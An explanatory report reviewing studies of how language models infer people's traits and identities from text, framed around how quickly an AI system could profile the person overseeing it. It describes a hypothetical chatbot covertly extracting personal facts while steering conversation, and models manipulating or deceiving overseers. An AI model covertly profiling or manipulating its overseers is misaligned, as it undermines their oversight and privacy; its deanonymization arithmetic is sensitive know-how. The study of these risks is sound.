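# Inferring personal traits from short conversations with language models

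## What trait inference is and how a guess is scored

Trait inference means guessing a lasting fact about a person, such as where they live, how old they are or how anxious they tend to be, from what they wrote and how they wrote it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sometimes do this from a single sentence. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains on an online forum about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The commuter doesn't name a city, but OpenAI's model GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, where a hook turn is an unusual right turn made from the left-hand lane.

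Inference differs from disclosure, in which the person states the trait. In *Listening between the Lines*, Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two sentences about the same job. "I work for Microsoft as a software engineer" discloses the job, while "I write product code in Redmond" only implies it, to a reader who knows that Microsoft has its headquarters there. To measure how much a system would miss by relying on disclosure alone, they compared neural networks they had trained to infer traits with a hypothetical perfect extractor, which catches every explicit mention of a trait and always picks the right one when there are several. The extractor routinely did much worse than the networks on film scripts, Reddit discussions and crowdsourced chats.

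Inference is different from memorization. If someone's home town was on a web page in the training data, a model may be able to repeat it without drawing any conclusion from the way that person writes. Staab and colleagues point out that memorization can expose only people whose details were in the training data, while inference works on any text, including a message typed a minute ago. A correct guess about an old public text may be recall rather than inference, so a careful test includes some texts that are newer than the model.

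Researchers were guessing traits from text long before chatbots. Starting in 2013, a yearly contest called PAN asked entrants to identify authors' sex and age, mostly from tweets. Other groups, whose work Tigunova and colleagues survey, tried to infer political orientation, ethnicity, region, personality and occupation, and psychologists estimated personality from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. These systems typically needed labelled examples for each trait, and many relied on features specific to one site, such as hashtags or friend lists. A general-purpose language model needs neither, and Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat all the earlier approaches by a clear margin on the 2018 PAN task.

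### Why predicting text teaches a model about authors

Developers do not have to teach a language model to profile people. They train it on an enormous body of text to do one thing, which is to estimate the probability of the next word given the words so far:

P(next word | words so far)

That probability depends on who is writing. Kim and Escobedo-Land (2015), in *OkCupid Data for Introductory Statistics and Data Science Courses*, published the profiles of 59,946 San Francisco-area users of the dating site OkCupid, each with up to ten short essays. The word "wine" appears in the essays of 20.1% of the women and 11.7% of the men. A program that has inferred the writer's sex from earlier sentences can therefore better estimate the chance of "wine" in the next one. Without that inference, its estimates would repeatedly be slightly wrong, and training consists of reducing such errors. The same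 holds for age, schooling, home region and anything else that affects word choice.

The same figures can be used to estimate the writer's gender from a word. About 40% of the profiles belong to women, so the starting odds that a woman wrote the essays are 40 to 60. If "wine" appears, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 20.1/11.7, which raises the chance that the writer is a woman to 54%. If "wine" does not appear, the chance falls to 38%. One word is weak evidence, so a confident guess has to combine many words.

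Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, wrote the author into the prediction task explicitly. Their version estimates

P(next word | words so far, the author's state)

where the program derives the author's state from that person's earlier texts. Ordinary language modelling is the special case in which the state is the same for everybody. An ordinary chatbot still gets some of the benefit, because within a conversation the person's earlier messages are among the words so far.

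Having an author's other writing helps a model predict that author's text. *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024) measures this using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word. Further training on a single author's text cut a model's perplexity on that author by 7.0% on average, and by 13.6% for an eighteenth-century writer. Some of that gain must come from period and subject matter, so these figures overstate what the person alone contributes. The gain is still enough to tell writers apart. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains one model per author and identifies who wrote a text by comparing how well each model predicts it.

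### The overseer and the number of rounds

This report focuses mainly on the overseer, someone who exchanges messages with an AI system and rates, approves, corrects or can stop it. A round is one message from the system and one reply from the person. The practical question is how many rounds would reveal a trait that the system could use to sway the overseer's decisions. This worry draws on the argument that deceiving someone for long requires understanding them well.

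A system can also influence what a person writes about next in a conversation, which it can't do with a collection of old posts. Staab and colleagues describe a chatbot with a public task, such as giving travel advice, and a hidden task of extracting personal facts. After each reply, it revises its guesses and steers the next message to refine them.

In many tests, a model reads a block of text and guesses a trait. The score is a percentage, which is easy to misread, rather than a count of rounds.

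### Accuracy and the base rate

*Language Models Model Us* (eggsyntax, 2024) describes a test that shows most of the ways this kind of test can go wrong. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, was given essays that OkCupid users had written about themselves in 2012, averaging about 300 words per person, and had to choose a label for each of five traits. Most runs covered 300 people.

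The correct answers came from the users' own dating-site profiles, so guesses were scored against what people chose to say about themselves. In the same data, Kim and Escobedo-Land found listed heights of 1 inch and 95 inches, and suspiciously many men listed at exactly six feet. Users probably reported their sex accurately, but they may have been less accurate about their age, which the study split at 30.

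| Trait | Base rate used | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Brier score of base rate | Brier score of GPT-3.5 | Brier score after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

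Accuracy is the share of people for whom the model chose the right label. It means little without the base rate, which is how common a trait value is in the group. Always guessing the most common value gives an accuracy equal to that value's base rate. GPT-3.5 guessed gender correctly for 86% of authors, well above the base rate of 50%. It guessed sexuality correctly for 67%, less than the 93% it would have scored by always guessing "straight".

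Those two base rates need a correction. *Language Models Model Us* took its baseline from the general population (for sexuality, from a Gallup survey), but the people tested were online daters in San Francisco in 2012. By the counts in Kim and Escobedo-Land, 60% of them were men and 86% were straight. The published Brier score for the sexuality baseline, a measure explained below, is consistent with this, since a forecast built on Gallup's figures could score as badly as 0.29 only if about one person in six in the test was not straight. With the corrected base rates, the model still beats the baseline on gender, by about 26 points instead of 36, and still falls short on sexuality, by about 19 points instead of 26. The base rate should always be that of the people tested, because a national figure can make a model look better or worse than it is.

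Kim and Escobedo-Land predicted sex from listed height alone and were right 83% of the time. For gender, then, 300 words of self-description were about as useful to GPT-3.5 as the person's height would have been.

Newer models need the same check. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, asked Claude to guess the traits of 1,000 users of the social network X from single posts averaging 92 characters. It got race right 79% of the time, but guessing "White" for everyone would have scored the same, because 79% of the panel was White. An accuracy of 79% could therefore reflect almost no ability to infer race. Claude correctly identified 96% of the White users and 17% of the Black users. It beat the base rate on gender (69% to 54%) and ideology (35% to 31%), but its accuracy on the other six traits was at or below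 the base rate. A single short post is a much poorer source than 300 words about oneself, so the result does not show that models have become worse at inferring traits.

### Confidence, the Brier score and calibration

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a hesitant guess from a certain one. The difference matters to anyone worried about what a system could do with its guesses, because a system that can tell its good guesses from its bad ones can act on only the good ones. The dating study therefore recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each label and computed a Brier score. This score is calculated by subtracting 1 from the probability of the correct label and 0 from the probability of each incorrect label, squaring each result, and adding the squares.

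Suppose a model says there is an 80% chance that the author is a woman and a 20% chance that he is a man. If a woman wrote the text, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If a man did, it is 0.8² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Lower is better. In this version the scale runs from 0, for complete certainty in the right answer, to 2, for complete certainty in the wrong one, and answering fifty-fifty between two labels always earns 0.50. (Another common version for two-way questions runs from 0 to 1, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

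The age row of the table shows why the Brier score is worth the extra trouble. GPT-3.5 was right about age 66% of the time, against a base rate of 53%, but its Brier score of 0.53 was slightly worse than the 0.50 for knowing nothing, because it gave far too high a probability to its wrong guesses.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of its "90% sure" guesses are correct. GPT-3.5 was not calibrated. A guesser that is right 86% of the time and always claims total certainty would get a Brier score of 0.28 on gender. GPT-3.5 scored 0.27, so its stated probabilities added almost nothing to its answers. Eggsyntax then adjusted the probabilities using isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed at about that level and never reverses the order of two cases. The Brier score fell to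 0.17 for gender and 0.31 for age, but barely changed for education and ethnicity. Accuracy hardly changed on any trait, because recalibration adds no information about the people being judged.

The calibrated score of 0.18 for sexuality is hard to believe. A forecast that matched this sample would label nearly everyone straight and be right at least 86% of the time, but the reported accuracy after calibration was 70%. Either the adjustment was not applied to the labels used to compute accuracy, or something else went wrong. The gender figures don't have this problem.

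A company profiling its customers can use any data it has to calibrate a model's probabilities, but a model acting by itself during a conversation has only its uncalibrated probabilities. For this reason, *Language Models Model Us* treats the uncalibrated results as the main ones.

Stated confidence still varies widely between models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. Random guessing would get a third right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 94% right while reporting an average confidence of 67%, whereas DeepSeek V4 got 23% right and reported 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Lee used only three texts and chose them because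 they go against stereotype (the teenager's is the most formal), so the results don't show how often models misjudge age in general. They are good evidence against relying on a model's own report of how much it has learned about someone.

### Checking what a score measures

A model can also score well because the essays state the answer, as they may have here with phrases like "I'm a guy who". When Eggsyntax dropped every profile containing words that reveal the author's sex, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%, so GPT-3.5 was relying almost entirely on implicit cues. (These side tests were separate runs, so their results differ slightly from 86%.)

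Another possible explanation is that the old OkCupid data was in GPT-3.5's training set and the model had memorized it. To test this, eggsyntax tried PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American school students that was too new to have been in the training data. Accuracy on gender fell from 90% to 80%, and memorization cannot explain the 80%. Some of the drop surely reflects harder material, since students arguing about phones in school write less about themselves than people looking for a date. Some of it may also reflect the base rate, since the more common gender made up 60% of the daters but only about half of the students.

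*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on the same student essays with GPT-4o, a newer and stronger model. GPT-4o gave a gender for only 8% of the essays because it was allowed to answer "uncertain", whereas GPT-3.5 had to pick a label. When GPT-4o did give a gender, it was right 92% of the time. It judged whether English was the student's first language for 99% of the essays and was right in 82% of those cases, although always answering "native" would have scored about 90%. An accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without the share of cases in which the model answered.

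The list of options matters as much as whether the model can abstain. With the three labels to choose from, Claude Fable 5 identified the seventeen-year-old in 33 of 36 trials. When Lee removed the labels and asked how old each writer was, the model came within three years of his age, or gave a range that included it, in only 26% of trials, so much of its earlier success had come from ruling out the other two people.

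Repeating the dating study on current models would be valuable. Its author has since called GPT-3.5 "absolutely ancient" and expects newer models to do much better. A repeat would need a copy of the data from before 2021, when Kim and Escobedo-Land shuffled the essays in the public release to protect the users. Essays in the shuffled release can't be matched to profiles.

### Scoring traits that come in degrees

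Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person fills in a questionnaire and receives a score on each. Someone might score high on extraversion, seeking company and talking easily, and middling on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low. Because these traits are matters of degree, unlike labels such as sex or city, researchers don't mark each guess right or wrong but measure how closely the guessed scores follow the questionnaire scores across many people.

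Guesses are usually scored by their correlation, r, with the measured scores. It is 1 if the guesses and scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if high guesses tend to go with low scores. If a model rates three people's extraversion at 2, 3 and 4 and their questionnaire scores are 20, 30 and 40, then r is 1, even though the scales differ.

Published results cover much of this range. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average r of .29 between Big Five scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts and the scores the users gave themselves. At the high end, *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) reports an r between .83 and .86 for bloggers' ages, using a model with eight billion parameters,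 a predictor trained for the purpose and typically about 1,200 words per author. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, guesses with an r of .29 correctly place a person above or below average about 59% of the time, and guesses with an r of .86 do so about 83% of the time. A correlation of .29 can be useful to an advertiser with a million customers, but for any one overseer the guess is little better than a coin toss.

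Bits provide a common unit for comparing labels with degrees and for measuring how quickly a conversation reveals information about a person. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so picking one person out of eight takes three bits. Choosing among Lee's three authors takes 1.585 bits. A trait holds less information when some values are much more common than others. Of the OkCupid users, 86% are straight, 9% gay and 5% bisexual, so before reading anything, there is only about 0.7 bit to learn about a user's sexuality.

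Accuracy figures also look less impressive when converted to bits. In a group split evenly between men and women, learning a person's sex provides one bit of information. A guess that is right 86% of the time for each sex provides only about 0.4 bits. Knowing whether the word "wine" appears provides, on average, about a hundredth of a bit about sex.

None of these figures measures how quickly a model picks up information about a person. *Language Models Model Us* lists this as an open question, and its author later proposed measuring how far a model's perplexity on a person's text falls as it sees more of that person's other text. Perplexity converts directly into bits, and the 7% reduction from training on a single author is about a tenth of a bit per word or piece of a word. This measure has the advantage of not needing a list of traits drawn up in advance. However, a model could become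 much better at predicting an overseer's favourite phrases without learning anything that would help to influence them, which is a weakness for anyone concerned about that influence.

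## Testing what a model infers about location, demographics and identity

The hook-turn example comes from the study that most later tests build on. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They had nine language models guess eight traits of each profile's author: location, place of birth, age, sex, education, occupation, income and relationship status. All the comments came from 381 forums where people tend to reveal something about themselves, such as forums for particular cities. Most profiles had less than 4,000 characters, about a page and a half of text, and the longest was about four and a half pages.

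Two of the researchers worked out the right answers themselves, without asking the Reddit users, by reading the profiles and writing down every trait they could infer. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were of it, and again for how hard it had been to find. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

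Invented comments, closely modelled on the real ones, illustrate the hardness ratings. At level 1 the writer more or less states the trait, for instance by mentioning a completed master's degree. A memory of watching the 1969 moon landing at age six is at level 2, because the reader only has to subtract. Changing "at age six" to "in first grade" raises it to level 3, because the reader must also know how old first-graders are. Level 4 usually requires looking something up, such as which city has a Stanley Park and zone-based fares. At level 5, a writer describes a baptism and a childhood outing to some ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum, and the reader has to infer Athens. About a quarter of the labels (311 of 1,184) were at level 1, so part of the test measures reading comprehension rather than inference.

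### GPT-4's results on Reddit profiles

Each model received an author's comments without the forum names. It had to reason step by step and then give three guesses for each trait, starting with the most likely. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and at least one correct guess in three for 95.2%. Larger size helped Meta's Llama 2, which scored 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest.

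| Trait | GPT-4's first guess right | Profiles scored | Share of the 520 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 279 | 54% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 41 | 8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 165 | 32% |
| Location | 86.2% | 232 | 45% |
| Age | 78.3% | 120 | 23% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 74 | 14% |
| Education | 67.8% | 115 | 22% |
| Income | 62.5% | 40 | 8% |

A correct guess about sex gives at most one bit of information. The location question was open-ended, and picking the right city out of several hundred gives eight bits or more. By that measure, the 86% for location is the most striking result in the table. A guess about age counted as correct if it was within five years.

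The three-guess figure overstates how well the model infers traits, because three guesses can cover both options for sex and three of the four for relationship status. Those two traits make up 42% of the labels. The figure is more informative for income, where GPT-4's score rose from 62.5% to 87% with a second guess. Staab and colleagues found that the model tended to rank "low income" ahead of "no income", which is a small error for most purposes.

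The models were generally less accurate on harder labels, except at level 4. For the five traits that the researchers later used in an anonymization test (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income), GPT-4 got 85% right at level 1, 78% at levels 2 and 3, 84% at level 4 and 69% at level 5. Accuracy rose at level 4 because GPT-4 already knew facts that people had to look up with a search engine, such as which city a local park or drink belongs to. The level 5 figure is based on only 13 labels.

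Reading the profiles took two people a week, or 112 hours in total, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or roughly four cents each. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the people were building the answer key and the script ran eight queries at once. It still shows that cost no longer limits who gets profiled. A chatbot provider could run such a prompt on every user, whereas a human investigator has to choose targets.

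To check for memorization, the researchers also gave several of the models the openings of 720 long comments and asked them to continue each one. The only close matches were text that appears all over the internet, such as well-known jokes and web addresses.

### What the selection of labels does to the score

The 520 profiles had eight traits each to infer, or 4,160 in total. The researchers found an answer for 1,184 of them and kept the 1,066 of which they were at least "quite certain". GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy therefore applies only to 26% of the traits, all of which a person had already managed to infer.

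The other 3,094 blanks have no labels to check guesses against. GPT-4 got 912 labels right, so its accuracy over all 4,160 blanks lies between 22%, if every other guess was wrong, and 96%, if every other guess was right. Neither extreme is plausible, but the experiment does little to narrow the range. GPT-4's 62.5% accuracy on income, for example, was measured on only one profile in thirteen.

The selection could also understate what a model can do, because the test doesn't count inferences that only a machine would make. A human reader notices a mention of a local park but not slightly more frequent use of the word "wine". Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 can infer more than a person from the same text. The researchers needed the forum names for 51 of their labels, and GPT-4 inferred many of those labels from the comments alone.

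A second problem is that the labels are also inferences. A second reader labeled about a quarter of the data, and the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were at least quite certain about. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, which suggests that some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. But two readers can agree and both be wrong. If a woman writes only about Linux servers, both readers and GPT-4 may infer that she is a man, and the test would count GPT-4's answer as correct.

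The 2018 PAN task offers a partial check because its data include every author's sex, whether or not a reader could have guessed it. GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 90.2% of 1,900 authors, half of them women, from 100 tweets each. That is a strong result without any selection by human readers, but it is almost eight points below the 97.8% for Reddit. Tweets differ from Reddit comments in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

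### Tests with self-reported answers

Asking people about themselves removes both problems, because everyone can be included and the answers don't depend on a reader's guess. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) surveyed 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who also donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers first used Meta's Llama 3.3 to delete messages in which people described themselves, with phrases such as "as a single mother". They then asked the same model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

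Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the model identifies with how often it is right when it names that group. The weighted average F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Their results for each group also let us calculate accuracy, which is easier to compare with a base rate. Llama 3.3 was right about country for roughly 81% of people (base rate 43%), about gender for 76% (base rate 66%) and about age bracket for 52% (base rate 40%).

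Of the three traits, the model inferred only country really well, partly because language often indicates it. Brazilians, for example, tend to write in Portuguese. The advantage on gender is ten points. The scores are much lower than in the Reddit study, which used GPT-4. Llama 3.3 is a later model, so a weaker model probably doesn't explain the gap. Some of it is due to the deletion of self-descriptions. People also write differently to a chatbot, because they mostly ask it for help, whereas on a forum they trade stories about their lives. The rest of the gap presumably comes from scoring every user.

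Llama 3.3 recognized 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It failed to identify a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis, often taking them for Americans or Britons. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes: technical topics suggested a man, technical skill suggested a Westerner, fluent English suggested an American, and up-to-date interests suggested someone young. Human labellers might well share these assumptions. If they do, a test like the one on Reddit would have counted many of these errors as correct answers.

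This matters for people who supervise AI systems, because many of them write to those systems about software in fluent English, the kind of text that misled Llama 3.3 most. A model would probably mistake a middle-aged Nigerian woman in that job for a young American man. The mistake gives her some privacy, but a system that acts on a wrong profile can still treat her badly.

Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of each history the model needed before its answer was right and stayed right. For country and gender, the median was the first 5%, the smallest portion they tried. For age, it was 70%. These figures exclude anyone the model never got right. Even 5% of an average history is several dozen messages, so the result is weak evidence about what a model can infer from a conversation of five or ten rounds.

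Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026), in *The Neighborhood*, studied something closer to a short encounter. They invited 262 people to try out a mock social network populated by bots for at least five minutes. They revealed only afterwards that a model could profile the participants from their activity there, and 218 people received a report. Judged against the recruitment platform's records, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about gender 78% of the time, in a group that was 52% male. It was right about age group 43% of the time and tended to guess too young.

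Those scores reflect more than writing, because GPT-4o also saw each person's profile, likes and follows. Some participants had typed in their own region, and others admitted to entering false details. Participants who did more on the site rated the guesses as slightly better (a correlation of .09), but this trend did not hold for people who clicked "like" on everything. Ratings from people who only created an account looked like the result of random guessing.

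Models can score much higher with more text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 208 Reddit users who had declared their age and sex in the tag beside their username. The researchers removed comments that revealed either trait, which left about 450 comments per person. Using the prompting method from the original Reddit study, GPT-4o got 92% right across the two traits.

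| Test | Text per person | Source of the answers | Model | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | About 11 comments | Human readers, inferable traits only | GPT-4 | 98% | 78% |
| Zaman and Garimella | A whole ChatGPT history | Survey | Llama 3.3 | 76% | 52% |
| Yu and colleagues | Five minutes or more of activity | Recruitment records | GPT-4o | 78% | 43% |
| Khan and colleagues | About 450 comments | Users' own tags | GPT-4o | 94% | About 90% |

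The age columns are not strictly comparable because each team used different rules for counting a guess as correct. Khan and colleagues used a lenient rule that accepted any range containing the true age. They also sampled people who display their age and sex beside their name, and such people probably make less effort than others to keep those details out of their comments.

*GraphProfiler* found that much of the information a model uses to infer a person's traits is in a small share of their comments. The method tracks which comments support each guess, and the median share was about 3%, or roughly a dozen comments out of 450. GPT-4o got 52% of the answers right when it saw only those comments, but 7.5% when it saw the same number of randomly chosen comments by the same person. A coin toss would do better than 7.5% on sex, so the model must usually have declined to answer. A dozen ordinary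 messages may therefore reveal very little about a person, even if a different dozen would reveal a great deal. A system that can influence what a person writes about could learn more by drawing out the revealing messages.

A single comment reveals only a little about its writer. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on single Reddit comments and measured how far they improved on always guessing the most common value. Gender was the easiest trait to infer, with a gain of 0.25 in F1, followed closely by whether the writer was American and whether they were under 25. The gains for personality types were 0.20 to 0.23. In an evenly split group, always giving the same answer earns an F1 of only 0.33 on this measure, while tossing a coin earns 0.50. A gain of 0.25 then means a score of about 0.58, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The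 researchers also kept only the most promising combinations of forum and trait, so the typical signal must be weaker.

How much a single message reveals depends on its purpose. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined messages that AI assistants write on a person's behalf in *InferPriv*. They gave five recent models a fictional user's history, including three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. Each model then had to answer a routine request, such as one about a hotel booking. A separate model read only the request and the reply and tried to guess the trait.

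OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the trait when told to protect the user's privacy. But it might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which is enough to suggest diabetes. In 25% of cases, the second model's three guesses included the right trait for at least one of five replies, after subtracting how often it would have guessed that trait anyway. The figure was 16% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who lets an assistant draft messages to another AI system could therefore reveal things they would never have written themselves.

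GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models as of late 2026, so the results from people's own writing probably understate what a current model can infer if it attempts the task. Zaman and Garimella point out that a commercial model might do worse because it may refuse.

### How facts add up to a name

A name is more useful to a system than any single trait, because the system can use it to look up what it would otherwise have to guess. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and each bit of information can halve the number of candidates, so 33 bits are enough to single out anyone. For someone known to be American, one of about 340 million people, a little over 28 bits are enough.

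A few precise facts can supply that many. As Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recall in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Rough arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. A ZIP code with 10,000 residents has about 5,000 of each sex. Over 80 years there are about 29,000 possible birth dates, so the expected number of other people with the same sex and birth date is

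5,000 / 29,000 ≈ 0.17

and the chance that there are none is e^(−0.17), or 84%. In bits, the ZIP code supplies about 15, the birth date another 15 and sex 1. That makes 31, comfortably more than the 28 required. With a town or city in place of the ZIP code, the share of Americans who are unique falls to about half, which is the figure that Staab and colleagues quote.

The traits in the tests above are much coarser than a birth date. If a model correctly infers that it is talking to a woman in her thirties who lives in Melbourne, about 400,000 people fit that description, and the model still needs more than 18 bits of information to identify her. Demographic guesses alone will rarely identify anyone in a large city. The remaining bits have to come from particulars, such as an employer, an unusual research topic or a talk at a conference, and two or three of these can be enough. The bits from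 each fact only add up if the facts are independent. Once a model knows that someone lives in Melbourne, learning that they follow Australian football adds very little information.

Lermen and colleagues measured how often an AI agent with web access could identify people by name from their online posts. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts and gave the agent the rest. It correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to answer in the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

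Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so they expect the 67% to be too high for ordinary users. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and has probably mentioned many details that a more careful person would leave out. The researchers argue that the error rate should apply better to ordinary users, because a well-calibrated agent should respond to having less information by declining to guess more often, not by making more wrong guesses. This assumes that the agent stays well calibrated for people unlike those in the test.

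Their second result is closer to an overseer's situation, because the text came from conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted transcripts in which scientists told an AI interviewer how they use AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues chose the 33 in which the scientist talked about past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged by hand that 9 of the names were right. Nobody can confirm those matches without asking the scientists, so the true number may be different. The 33 were also the most promising cases, and 9 correct names is 7% of all 125 transcripts. Still, each scientist had given one interview, about their work, and Anthropic had already tried to protect their identities.

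The same group also tested how identification depends on the number of candidates and the amount of shared information. In one experiment, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. When the number of candidate accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people found at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%. Picking one person from a pool 89 times larger takes about six and a half more bits of information, so the share fell by about two percentage points per extra bit. In the other experiment, they split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets. At the same precision, the method found 3% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

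### Recognizing an author by style

Lermen's agent relied mainly on what people said about themselves. People who reveal no personal facts may still be recognizable by their writing style, and the evidence on this has changed within a year.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to try to identify the writers of news articles. They gave it measurements of style, such as sentence length and vocabulary variety. With only web search and its own knowledge, it never identified the author. With a database of articles by many known writers, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time, and the author was among its first three guesses 15.6% of the time.

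The agent did much better when asked whether one particular journalist had written an article. It reached an F1 of 0.83 with 500 samples of that journalist's work, and 0.67 with ten. Half of the articles in the test were by that journalist, so always answering yes would also have scored 0.67, and ten samples barely helped. The benefit of adding more samples levelled off at around 300. On these results, an overseer would run little risk of being identified by their writing style unless the system already held a large collection of their writing.

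For some overseers, current models do have such a collection, because it was in their training data. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, can name the person who wrote a text from that text alone. The models had no list of candidates, no web access and no writing samples to compare. Their accuracy depended on how familiar they were with the writer, and so on how much of that person's work was probably in the training data.

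If an overseer is a researcher with a long-running blog, the model might recognize them from their first long message. It could then draw on everything it learned about them in training, including opinions they never mention in the conversation. It can't do this for a contractor who has published nothing, so it has to infer each of their traits from what they write.

Overseers can get some idea of which group they belong to by giving a model their name or username and asking how well it knows them. The same paper found that a model's answer to this question predicts how accurately it will recognize the person's writing. This self-report is more useful than the confidence figures in Lee's test of the three exam answers, which mostly had no relation to accuracy. But it assumes that the model answers honestly, which an overseer checking for manipulation cannot take for granted.

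## Testing what a model infers about personality and beliefs

Researchers usually check a model's guesses about personality against a questionnaire, on which people rate how well statements such as "I get stressed out easily" describe them. Age and home city have a correct answer to check against, but personality does not. People misjudge themselves, interpret the same statement differently and change their answers from one day to the next. A guess can therefore be right about a person even when it disagrees with their questionnaire.

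### How the questionnaire limits the score

Psychologists treat a questionnaire score as the sum of two parts:

score = true level of the trait + random error

A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in people's true levels. Even a guesser who knew every true level exactly could not predict the errors, so the best correlation it could reach is

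highest possible r = √reliability

This follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance of the true levels with the scores equals the variance of the true levels, so the correlation simplifies to the standard deviation of the true levels divided by that of the scores. If half of the variance in scores is error, the reliability is .50, and even predictions that matched everyone's true level exactly would correlate with the scores at only .71.

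Researchers often estimate a questionnaire's reliability from how well people's answers to different questions about the same trait agree. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates for the BFI-10, which has two questions per trait, based on answers from 518 American adults. The estimates ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness, which puts the ceilings at .66 and .83. The true ceilings are probably somewhat higher, because this method underestimates reliability when the two questions cover different sides of a trait.

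Adding questions raises the ceiling on the correlation a guesser can reach, because the errors in individual answers partly cancel out. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, twenty openness questions as good as those two would have a reliability of .88 and a ceiling of .94. A low correlation with a long questionnaire is therefore much stronger evidence that the guesser knows little than a low correlation with a short one.

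The ceiling applies only to a guesser who knows the trait and nothing else. A model that also detected someone's habit of agreeing with every statement could exceed the ceiling, because it would be predicting how that person fills in forms. Self-reports also measure how people see themselves, which for some purposes is more useful to know than how they behave.

### Facebook posts

The average r of .29 mentioned earlier comes from *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz of Columbia University studied 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-question personality test through a Facebook app. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each person's latest 200 status updates (about 3,400 words) in batches of 20, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They instructed the models to score the text on the Big Five, without giving examples of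 correct answers.

GPT-4 averaged .31 and GPT-3.5 averaged .27, and every trait fell between .22 and .33. With twenty questions per trait, the ceiling should be above .9, so the questionnaire explains very little of the shortfall. If scores follow a bell curve, the information in a guess is

bits = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

which gives 0.06 bits for an r of .29. Guesses about all five traits would together supply about a third of a bit.

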